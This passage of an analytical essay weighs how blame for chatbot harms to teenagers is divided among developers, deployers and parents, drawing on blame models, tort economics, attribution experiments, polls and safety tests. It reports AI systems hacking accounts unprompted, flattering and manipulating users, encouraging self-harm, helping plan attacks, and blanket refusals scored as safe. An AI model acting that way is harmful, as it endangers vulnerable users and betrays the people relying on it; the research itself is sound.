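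"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. After they shoot, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each knew there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets.

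Suppose the deployer in the invented case knew that the model encouraged self-harm in one in ten conversations like this one, and that half of parents respond to alerts. If the model encourages self-harm, the missing alert's degree of responsibility is 1 if the parent would have responded and 1/2 if not. If the model does not encourage self-harm, the degree is 0. The deployer's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.075.

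Suppose the parent thought an app had a 1 in 1,000 chance of encouraging self-harm, and assumed a company would send an alert if it did. The parent's degree of blame for not being ready to respond is then 0.001. The deployer and the parent each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the deployer's degree of blame is 75 times the parent's.

The degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know this, the degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs the doctor should have had, because the danger is well documented. The same applies to a developer that never tested long conversations. If we use what everyone knows after the injury, the deployer's and the parent's degrees of blame both return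 to 1/2, which is one way to see why hindsight is unfair to parents.

This degree of blame is narrower than blameworthiness because it leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had. Friedenberg and Halpern come a little closer to it by including the cost of acting differently and the possibility of acting together. They imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will die if ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would be useless. Individually the fishermen are hardly to blame, but the group is very much to blame if it could easily have agreed on a limit. The same is true of chatbot companies that each skip age checks because their rivals do.

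In their formula, a group's blame is the amount by which it could have lowered the probability of harm, reduced in proportion to the burden of doing so. Suppose repairing the model, sending the alert and responding to it each have a burden of 10, where 100 excuses a party completely. The developer's blame is then 0.63, and the deployer and the parent have 0.13 each. If the parent works nights and responding has a burden of 70, the parent's blame drops to 0.03, which seems right. But the deployer's blame also drops to 0.03, because an alert is of little use when the parent can hardly answer it. A company should not be less to blame because its users' parents work nights. To avoid this, we should add another option to the formula, such as alerting a crisis service.

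### Responsible for the fact that no one is responsible

Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter condition in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. A party is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did. In the invented case, only the developer meets this condition. But suppose no reasonable test could have found the flaw, and we treat the model's failure as a fact of nature. The deployer could not have guaranteed the teenager's safety, because the parent might have missed the alert, and the parent could not have guaranteed it because no alert came. Nobody is then responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap.

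Jiang and Naumov then note that the deployer could have prevented the gap. If it had sent an alert, the parent could have prevented the injury and would have been responsible for not doing so. The deployer therefore has what they call second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible. They prove that if each of n parties acts once, in sequence, and the harm was avoidable, someone always has responsibility of some order up to n.

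The theorem assumes that each party knows what the earlier parties did, but parents rarely know this. A company could also use alerts to protect itself, because under this test an alert makes the parent responsible even if the parent is asleep. Someone should count as able to prevent a harm only if they had a realistic chance to prevent it.

### What it costs to prevent harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi brought economics to accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, is more critical but also considers it a classic. Calabresi held that accident law should mainly aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, usually by putting responsibility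 on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid accidents at the lowest cost.

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 teenage users, each from a different family, and the expected loss from injuries is $20 million a year. The company can adopt safeguards that cost $3 million a year and cut the risk by 60%. Parental controls cut the remaining risk by 30%. Setting them up by hand takes $100 worth of each family's time a year, but if they are on by default, checking them takes only $10 worth.

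If both the company and the parents act, the safeguards leave 40% of the original risk and the controls leave 70% of that. The remaining loss is $20 million × 0.4 × 0.7, or $5.6 million.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| Parents alone, by hand | $10m | $14m | $24m |
| Company alone | $3m | $8m | $11m |
| Company, and parents by hand | $13m | $5.6m | $18.6m |
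| Company, and parents by default | $4m | $5.6m | $9.6m |

The company is the cheapest cost avoider, but the total cost is lowest when both parties act. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that looking for a single cheapest avoider makes sense only if either party could prevent the accident alone. When precautions work together, each party should take those that save more than they cost.

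Once the company has acted, the controls prevent another $2.4 million of harm, or $24 per family. Asking parents to spend $100 worth of time to prevent $24 of harm is wasteful, but asking for $10 worth is reasonable. The last two rows of the table differ only in how the company designed its controls, so what we can reasonably ask of parents depends on that design. Designing good defaults also costs money, but with these figures the company could spend up to another $1.4 million a year on them before the total rose above that for safeguards alone.

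The average benefit of parental controls can understate their value to the families who most need them. Suppose 5,000 of the teenagers are in serious distress and account for half of the expected loss, or $2,000 each. The company's safeguards reduce that to $800, and controls would prevent another $240. For these families, even the slow set-up is worthwhile, since it takes $100 of a parent's time. A parent who knows that a child is struggling therefore has good reason to set up the controls, although requiring every parent to do so would waste millions of dollars.

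### What liability rules encourage companies and parents to do

If families bear all the losses, the company saves nothing by spending $3 million on safety. It might lose customers by not spending the money, but only if they can tell that its app is dangerous. Shavell shows that when buyers can't observe how safe each firm's product is, firms have no reason to take care unless they are liable.

Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury. It would choose the safeguards, because spending $3 million on them and paying $8 million in damages is less than paying $20 million in damages without them. Under a negligence rule, the company pays damages only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the safeguards, the company spends $3 million on them and families bear the remaining $8 million in harm.

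The company has the same safeguards under negligence and strict liability, but may not have the same number of users. With those safeguards in place, the remaining loss is $80 a year per teenager. If the app is worth only $50 a year to a teenager beyond what it costs to run, it does more harm than good. A careful company would still sign that teenager up under a negligence rule, because it doesn't pay the $80. Strict liability would discourage this by making the company pay for the loss.

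Economists worry that strict liability makes victims careless, since they expect compensation. This risk seems small when chatbots harm children, because hardly any parent would neglect a child's safety in the hope of compensation.

Comparative fault divides damages by each party's share of fault. In one real case, a jury divided fault 70/30. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for the $100,000 injury to the deployer, 30% to the developer and 10% to the parent. The deployer would owe $60,000 and the developer $30,000. Whether the family loses the other $10,000 depends on local law. Shavell argues that if courts set the right standard of care for everyone, people will meet it to avoid paying, and the exact division will hardly affect their behavior. In the example above, the right standard would require most parents to keep default controls on, but not to spend $100 worth of time setting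 up badly designed ones.

If the deployer is bankrupt, the family may collect only the developer's $30,000. *Joint and several liability* prevents this by letting an injured person recover the full damages from any responsible party, who must then try to collect from the others. The developer would have to pay $90,000 and might never recover the deployer's $60,000. Someone has to bear the deployer's unpaid share. Assigning it to the developer may seem harsh, since the developer has only 30% of the fault, but it chose to do business with the deployer, while the teenager had no way to check the deployer's finances.

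Dividing damages among the parties can also weaken their incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the deployer pays 1/6 of all damages, as its Shapley value suggests, and could spend $1 million on better alerts that would prevent $3 million of harm. It would save only $500,000 in damages, so it would not buy them. Shavell shows that if the parties act independently, this problem arises under any strict liability rule in which their shares add up to the harm. A negligence rule can avoid it, because a party that is careless when everyone else has been careful must pay for the whole harm. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied the Shapley value to cases in which several people's acts cause harm in sequence, and found that it agreed well with some earlier court decisions. This is evidence that judges find such shares fair, but it does not show that the shares lead companies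 to take enough care.

### Firms that can't pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it may spend too little on preventing harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a two-person deployer has $1 million in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its app causes $20 million of harm. Safeguards costing $50,000 would cut that chance to 0.4%. They would lower the expected harm from $200,000 to $80,000, so they are worth buying. But the firm can pay at most $1 million, so its own expected payment would fall only from $10,000 to about $4,000. A firm that cared only about money would not spend $50,000 to save about $6,000.

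Shavell discusses several remedies:

- A court could hold another party with some control over the firm liable as well. If a developer had to pay for harm caused by its insolvent customers, it would probably check them more carefully before renting them a model.
- The state could require liability insurance. This makes firms safer if insurers can see how careful they are and charge accordingly, but it can make them more careless if insurers can't.
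- The state could tax the expected harm. The small firm can afford $200,000 a year, and would buy the safeguards to cut its tax to $80,000.
- A regulator could simply require the safeguards, though it may not know which ones are worth their cost.

Parents can also be liable for harm that their children do to others. Shavell defends this with the example of a teenager who doesn't realise how dangerous a motorboat is to swimmers. A parent may know better and can stop the teenager from using it. The argument is weaker for a teenager who attacks a classmate after months of talking to a chatbot, because a parent can't see those private conversations.

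### Unknown probabilities and unfair savings

All the figures in these examples are invented, and most of the real ones are unknown. Some of the conclusions would hold even if the figures were far off. The company's safeguards are worth $3 million if they cut the risk by more than 15%, so it doesn't much matter whether they cut it by 40% or 60%. The case for default controls is more sensitive to errors. After the company has acted, the controls must cut the remaining risk by more than 12.5% to justify even $10 of each parent's time, and controls that a teenager can easily get around may not do that.

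Courts also have trouble telling which injuries a chatbot caused. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 distressed teenagers would be badly injured in a year without the chatbot, and 30 with it. The chatbot is then responsible for a third of the injuries, but nobody can tell which ones. Shavell explains that courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause, so the company would pay nothing. Under proportional liability, it would pay a third of each family's loss. This gives it the right incentive, though some families would receive money for injuries the chatbot did not cause, and the court would still need to know both injury rates. Shavell also cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

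The $20 million loss also depends on the price put on injury and death. Posner describes how economists infer this price from what people accept in return for small risks. If people want $500 to accept a one in 10,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $5 million. But much of the evidence comes from adults who choose dangerous jobs, and a 15-year-old in distress has made no such choice. Courts often base damages for a death on lost earnings, which are low for children because they would not have earned for many years. Shavell thinks such damages deter too little and suggests adding fines paid to the state.

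Finally, the cheapest way to prevent a harm may be unfair. Calabresi said that justice limits the search for savings, but Posner complains that Calabresi never clearly specified this limit and rarely applied it. In the earlier example of the man with a delusion about his neighbour, it might cost the neighbour $5,000 to move away and cost the company far more to repair its model. She would then be the cheapest cost avoider, but it would be wrong to make her leave her home because of a product she never used.

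## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame

Jurors who have to divide damages among several parties rely mostly on ordinary ideas about cause and fault, and are unlikely to calculate a Shapley value. Psychologists study these ideas by giving people a short story about a harm and asking them to rate how much each party is to blame. Pollsters usually ask about whole groups, such as parents or companies. The answers help predict verdicts and show which rules voters would accept, though a majority can be wrong about who is to blame.

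### How much blame people give the user

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a version of a story in which an AI or its user hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and millions of dollars are lost. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how blameworthy it was and how well it could have foreseen what happened. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

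In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user called Henry Brown had asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and that hacking was the AI's own idea. On average, they rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the loss. The second experiment compared three versions of the story, with just over 50 readers each, and found that Brown's rating depended mostly on whether he had asked for the hack. When he explicitly ordered it, his causal rating was 82 and the AI's was 62. When he asked only for money, his was 51 and the AI's was 80. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal for itself.

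The fourth experiment added a developer to the story. About 80 people read that Brown ordered the hack, and that the developer had found in testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Another 78 read that Brown asked only for money, and that the developer had not tested its system properly. The table compares their average ratings with those from the second experiment, which did not mention a developer.

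| Story | User: cause / blame | AI: cause / blame | Developer: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, no developer mentioned | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer knew of the danger | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| User asks only for money, no developer mentioned | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| User asks only for money, developer tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

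People gave the developer high blame ratings in both versions, even though it was far removed from the hack. They blamed it about as much for testing too little as for ignoring what its tests had found, which suggests that companies can't rely on ignorance to protect them from blame. But Brown's conduct also differed between the two versions, so this is not a clean comparison of the two kinds of carelessness.

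Mentioning a careless developer lowered Brown's ratings when he had only wanted money, but not when he had ordered the crime. People seem to treat a company's carelessness as a partial excuse only for a user who meant no harm. A teenager who confides in a companion app is more like this kind of user, although nobody in these stories was a child or in distress.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduces the causal role people give the user but not the one they give the AI. The evidence for that contrast is rather weak. The AI's causal rating also fell, by about half as much as the user's, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically reliable. The ratings also came from separate experiments, with different participants whose average ages were 38 and 46.

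Readers of the version with too little testing also learned that the developer expected users to supervise the AI continuously, and that Brown had gone grocery shopping instead. They still gave Brown less than half as much blame as the developer. So a company that tells families to supervise its product may not shift much blame onto them, at least if jurors also hear that the company tested the product too little.

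The third experiment swapped the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, people gave Brown 87 for blame and the AI 57. When the AI told him only to make money and the hacking was his own idea, they gave the AI 26. These results suggest that if a mentally well adult attacked a neighbour because a chatbot urged him to, most people would probably blame him more than the chatbot, but would not excuse the chatbot. The experiment did not measure how much people blamed the company behind the AI.

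People can blame users even when the AI clearly behaves badly. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) reports reactions to several such scenarios, and in each one, some participants faulted the human. "You can always just walk away," one participant said of a person who kept arguing with an AI. That is harder to say of a lonely teenager who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months.

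### The chatbot and the company behind it

If people treat a chatbot as the culprit, they may forget about its makers. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, studied this with 298 people. Participants read about a patient who used a mental health service on a clinician's recommendation and harmed herself a few hours later. The service was either an AI assistant or a man answering a helpline, and, depending on the version, the AI or the man was kind, followed a script or was uncaring. Participants then rated the AI or helpline worker, the clinician and the service's founder, who had designed the AI or trained the helpline worker. One question was "To what extent is the agent blameworthy of the outcome?"

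When the human therapist on the helpline was uncaring, people blamed him much more than the founder. When the AI was uncaring, their blame for it did not differ reliably from their blame for its founder or for the human therapist. They seem to have seen the founder as more closely connected to software than to an employee. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives".

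Only about 50 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the AI and its founder. The founder's company both built the assistant and offered it to patients, so the results can't show how people would divide blame between a developer and a separate deployer. They do suggest that a company in both roles will find it hard to shift blame onto its chatbot.

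Qiao and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the patient, because they considered the subject too sensitive. Some participants still held her responsible when they explained their ratings. This came up 24% of the time when the therapist was kind, 10% when the therapist followed a script and 4% when the therapist was uncaring. People may therefore be more likely to blame a user when the chatbot sounds kind. That could mislead them about companion chatbots, which can be affectionate and still do harm.

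Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 for *The Siren Song of LLMs*. The participants compared manipulative and neutral replies in eleven scenarios and said who was responsible for the manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 blamed nobody. When a chatbot invented academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. When a chatbot flattered the user excessively, 6 blamed the user for being taken in.

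Shi and colleagues found that people who noticed a manipulation and saw it as deceptive often blamed the company's design choices, while people who missed it or thought it was normal more often blamed the model or the user. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised the manipulation when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery. People may therefore blame a company less when its companion chatbot does harm through months of flattery than when the chatbot sends one shocking message.

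Seeing an alternative reply can change how people judge a chatbot's answer. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise heart-warming, but felt deceived after she read the neutral reply. Jurors may react similarly if a lawyer shows them how a safer chatbot would have answered. The 34 participants were young, and many studied computing or design, so the counts are weak evidence about the wider public.

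Disclaimers had a less certain effect. One participant thought both the model and the company were responsible, but that the disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". Carro and Lagnado mention a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which found that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. If the same is true of companies, a companion app persona designed to seem alive could also draw blame away from whoever wrote it.

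People's judgments also depend on how many parts a story mentions. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment, some participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate tool, which carried it out. In the version where Brown had only asked for money, his causal rating was 25 when the AI had these two parts and 51 when it was a single system, even though his request was the same. A family's lawyer might therefore do better to describe the model, the persona and the alert system separately than to talk about "the chatbot".

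### What people expect of parents

None of the bank-hacking or therapy stories included a parent. The survey in *I don't Want You to Die* did ask about parents, but it concerned a different kind of harm, the loss of a companion robot called Moxie after its maker ran out of money and shut the service down. The 72 American adults surveyed watched a four-minute video of distressed children losing their robots, then ticked everyone they thought "bears responsibility for this situation".

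Participants chose the robot company most often. The answer options may have contributed to this, because four of the six named options were parts of the industry (manufacturers, robot companies, software developers and marketing teams), and the other two were parents and government. Participants had also just watched children cry over a product that a company had switched off, and many said the company should have designed the robot to keep working offline.

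Criticism of the decision to buy the robot came from non-parents, but parents did not simply excuse other parents. One parent wrote that technology should not be "a babysitter or part-time parent", and some wanted a gradual shutdown or a counsellor for the children. Republicans put more emphasis on parents, and Democrats on the company. One researcher coded the written answers, and there were 35 people in each parental group and only 14 Democrats and 16 Republicans, so these differences are more a reason to run a larger survey than a finding about the public.

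Two larger polls seem to contradict each other. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 1,454 people, conducted in November and December 2025. When chatbots harm young people, 56% of respondents held AI companies primarily responsible, 12% parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% government. In the United States, Rasmussen Reports' *Parents Must Protect Kids From Online Risks, Most Believe* found that 59% named parents, 21% companies that provide internet service and 13% the government.

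The two polls differed in their questions as well as their countries. Rasmussen asked who has the "most responsibility to protect children and teenagers from dangerous material on the Internet". That question was about a duty to prevent harm across the whole internet, while the Canadian one was about harm that had already happened and the companies whose chatbots had caused it. An internet service provider is also a much less obvious culprit than a company that designed a companion chatbot. Someone could consistently believe that parents should protect their children online and that an AI company is responsible when its chatbot injures a child.

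Many Canadians saw a role for both companies and parents. Between 74% and 80% supported each of several safeguards, including age verification and parental oversight. Since 56% held companies primarily responsible, at least 30% of all respondents must have held that view and also supported parental oversight. In the United States, a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found that 91% of parents and 92% of children considered parents responsible for teaching children about online safety. Parents may accept that duty without accepting blame for a product they didn't design. Only 27% of the parents surveyed thought technology companies were effective at protecting their children from harmful content.

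### Questions that push people towards an answer

The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports that 79% of American voters in its poll thought companies should "definitely" or "probably" be legally liable if following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. Answers varied little by income, education or choice of presidential candidate. This is good evidence that voters dislike the idea of immunity for AI companies. But respondents were asked only about the company's liability, not anyone else's, and were not told whether the company had been careless. Taken literally, a "yes" supports strict liability, though many respondents may have been picturing a reckless company.

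The question also mentions no drawbacks. In the same poll, 75% of voters wanted to hold chatbots that give medical advice to the standards of licensed advisers. The article itself warns that liability for all medical advice could lead companies to stop their chatbots from giving any, including advice that has saved lives by sending people to an emergency room. Some of those voters might have answered differently if the question had mentioned this risk.

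Other polls use leading questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* asked whether Congress should prioritise "preventing states from passing their own AI laws", which could slow the industry's growth, or "passing guardrails to protect children" from harms including sexual exploitation and suicide. Pollsters randomised the format, but the choice was still unfair because someone who wanted a single strict national law in place of fifty state laws would have had no good option.

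Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), a poll of 1,000 voters for a campaign group, went further in a question about social media. It told respondents that trial evidence showed companies had "buried research showing their products had damaging effects", then asked whether Big Tech should be held accountable for what the trial had revealed. Hardly anyone would say no after that introduction, so a large majority saying yes would be weak evidence of what people thought beforehand.

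Academic surveys can have unclear options too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had participants rank the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one scenario, a small restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. The restaurant is a deployer, but participants could easily take it for the user. Because developer and deployer share one option, participants also can't show that they blame the restaurant but not the company that built its chatbot, or vice versa. Nor can they rank two parties as equally to blame, which separate 0–100 ratings would allow.

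### Predicting juries and judging fairness

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, uses clearer questions. Participants decide separately for the victim, the AI's user and its deployer whether that party contributed to the harm, did so intentionally, should have prevented it because of a role, promise or earlier warning, and could have prevented it "with reasonable effort". These questions separate the duty to prevent harm from the ability to prevent it. In the invented case, a juror could say that the parent was able to take the phone away but had received no warning that would have required it.

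Such studies can help predict verdicts because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. But reading a short story is very different from sitting through a trial. Qiao and colleagues' participants spent about six minutes on the task and received 90 pence, while jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days or weeks, follow a judge's instructions and have to persuade one another. The stories also specify facts that the parties in a real trial might dispute, such as whether the AI's conduct contributed to the loss. People who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with technology than a typical juror.

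Hindsight affects all of these ratings, since participants learn about the harm before they judge anyone. In the version of the bank story with too little testing, they also read that, according to experts, proper tests could have anticipated the failure. They gave the developer 62 for foreseeing the loss, which must partly reflect what they had read. Researchers could measure the bias by asking a second group to judge the same decisions without knowing the outcome. Hindsight is less of a problem when the ratings are used to predict verdicts, because jurors also know the outcome, but it is a serious problem when they are used to decide what a company should have known.

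The polls suggest that many voters would welcome a law holding companies responsible for harm their chatbots do to children, and that few would want parents to have no role. This matters to legislators because an unpopular law may not last. But a popular law isn't necessarily fair, and the people who answered these polls had not studied what any company knew or what any parent could see.

Some of the judgements also change for reasons that have little to do with fairness. People halved Brown's causal rating when the story described the AI as two components instead of one, although this did not make him less responsible. They also blamed him more when he had asked for the crime, which is easier to defend, and most moral philosophers would agree with them.

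Researchers could study how jurors would treat the parent in the invented case by varying whether the app offered alerts, whether the parent had turned them on and whether they worked. If people blamed the parent more just because a setting existed, even one that never sent an alert, that would be good evidence that parental controls can turn parents into moral crumple zones.

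## Tests of chatbot safeguards and parental controls

It is less fair to blame a parent for leaving an alert off if the alert would not have worked. Companies describe their protections on help pages, and outside groups test them, usually by posing as teenagers in trouble. ChatGPT is a useful example because OpenAI describes its protections in some detail and testers have examined them closely.

### How the protections work

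The developer builds the first protection into the model by training it to discourage self-harm and direct people to help. OpenAI has also written principles for how its models should treat users under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

Training makes a bad reply less likely but can't rule it out, so companies add classifiers, separate programs that sort messages by risk. A classifier might add a helpline number, block a reply or pass the conversation to another model. In 2025 OpenAI began sending emotional conversations to more restrictive models through what The Decoder called a "safety router". *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that all the companies it discusses have at least a filter that reacts to words or phrases in a single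 message. Such a filter can easily miss a teenager who never uses those words.

Other protections depend on the user's age. OpenAI asks for it when people sign up for ChatGPT, then runs a program that estimates whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the clues the program uses, such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active and how old the account is. If the program estimates that the user is probably a minor, it switches the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings that OpenAI launched in August 2026. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside firm, Persona, to get the adult version back.

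Parents can use ChatGPT's parental controls only by linking their own account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, which the other must accept. The parent can then block ChatGPT during certain hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation, but can't read the teenager's conversations. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

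Linking also turns on distress alerts. If a conversation suggests self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers assess it before OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alert names the type of concern but includes no transcript. OpenAI warns that this is not real-time monitoring and may miss some dangers. For violence, OpenAI notifies the parent only if it deactivates the account. A parent who might have stopped an attack on a classmate could therefore hear nothing from OpenAI until it had decided to deactivate the account.

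Adults have had a similar option since May 2026, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that a user names one person, who must agree to take part. That person may receive a message if software and reviewers see a serious risk of suicide. The feature does not cover threats to other people, so it would not warn anyone about a man with a delusion about his neighbour.

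| Protection in ChatGPT | Is it on from the start? | Who must act for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Training and classifiers | Yes | OpenAI |
| Stricter settings for teenagers | Only if the account's stated or estimated age is under 18 | The teenager, by giving a true age, or OpenAI, by estimating it correctly |
| Blocked hours | No | The parent and teenager link accounts, and the parent sets the hours |
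| Alerts to a parent | Only after linking | The parent and teenager stay linked, OpenAI detects and reviews the danger, and the parent responds |
| Trusted contact for adults | No | The user names someone who accepts, OpenAI detects and reviews the danger, and the contact responds |

Google and Meta divide the work differently. Google requires a parent-managed account before a child under 13 can use Gemini, so the parent doesn't need the child to accept an invitation. This gives the parent more control over access but doesn't make the replies safer. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page rates the under-13 version "High Risk". Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, which helps only if parents know about the characters and object to them.

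Character.AI went further in late 2025 and ended open-ended chat for users under 18. This requires nothing of parents and protects a child even if no software would have recognised the crisis. But it works only if the company knows who is under 18. The teenager in the invented case, who gave a false age, might still have had access to the companion.

### Tests of how chatbots reply

Some tests send messages directly to a developer's model, and others use the finished app, with its persona and filters. If the model fails when tested alone, the developer has something to fix. If the model does well alone but the app does badly, the deployer's changes are the more likely cause. Few studies run both tests on the same product, so outsiders often can't tell which company's work failed.

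The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds who asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and wrote 20 prompts for each persona (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*). They repeated the questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then supplied the harmful material.

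In the peer-reviewed study *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. One researcher played three adolescents: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a drug problem. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

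| Share of conversations in which the chatbot... | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the adolescent needed more care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the adolescent to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The companions did worst in the kind of conversation they seem most likely to attract. The study tested each chatbot in only three conversations, so it is weak evidence about any single product, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. Only seven of the 15 companions had a published policy on self-harm, while all ten assistants did. The companies behind the other eight companions could very likely have written one.

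Chatbots handle explicit statements better than hints. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a pilot study of ten therapy and companion bots, all ten reacted to explicit mentions of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews media for families, tested four leading chatbots with Stanford's Brainstorm lab. It found that the chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit suicide content but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

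Newer models do better, though not evenly. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) sent 500 single messages to seven models and counted the replies that made a risk to a child worse. Overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the time. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 failed much less often than GPT-5.4. But eight of the twelve categories concern people who want to use AI to exploit children. Claude Fable 5 failed more often in the four categories where the child is the user, including 26% of the time when a child wanted the chatbot to replace a therapist and 17% when the child was becoming emotionally dependent. GPT-5.5 failed 44% of the time on emotional dependence.

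These scores might favour Anthropic's models, because three AI models graded the replies and one of Anthropic's had 70% of the weight in the final grade. The graders did agree with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another. The scoring also accepts refusals too readily. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request", the graders accepted it 99.9% of the time, though it would be a terrible reply to a child who has just mentioned suicide.

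Models give better answers when the input indicates that the user is a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Hints that the speaker was a child raised the models' scores by 9% to 47%, and stating the age raised them by a further 10% to 30%. A deployer can therefore improve a model's replies by giving it the user's age, without retraining it. This is one reason a false age matters even when the app has no special version for children.

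To test the danger to other people, CCDH and CNN set up accounts for two 13-year-olds, in the United States and Ireland, and asked ten chatbots for help with planning violent attacks. They collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped more than half the time. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* notes that the investigation seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. Still, the large differences between products make it hard for the companies behind the worst performers to argue that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that refuses such requests.

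### Long conversations

Many tests send a chatbot only one message, but a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot every night for weeks sends it thousands. *AI and Suicide Prevention* reports that OpenAI found its own safeguards weaken over many turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply does not reliably predict how a model behaves later.

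*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakening turn by turn. The researchers had one AI model play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability, including depression and psychosis. Each simulated user also tried to get something from the chatbot, such as approval of a false belief or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns each with nine chatbots, and a second AI model rated every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

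Ratings got worse as conversations continued, and did so fastest for users with mania or psychosis. The worst results came when normally helpful behavior, such as sympathy or reassurance, reinforced the user's particular problem. For example, someone who fears abandonment may become more dependent on a chatbot that promises always to be there. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss this gradual worsening.

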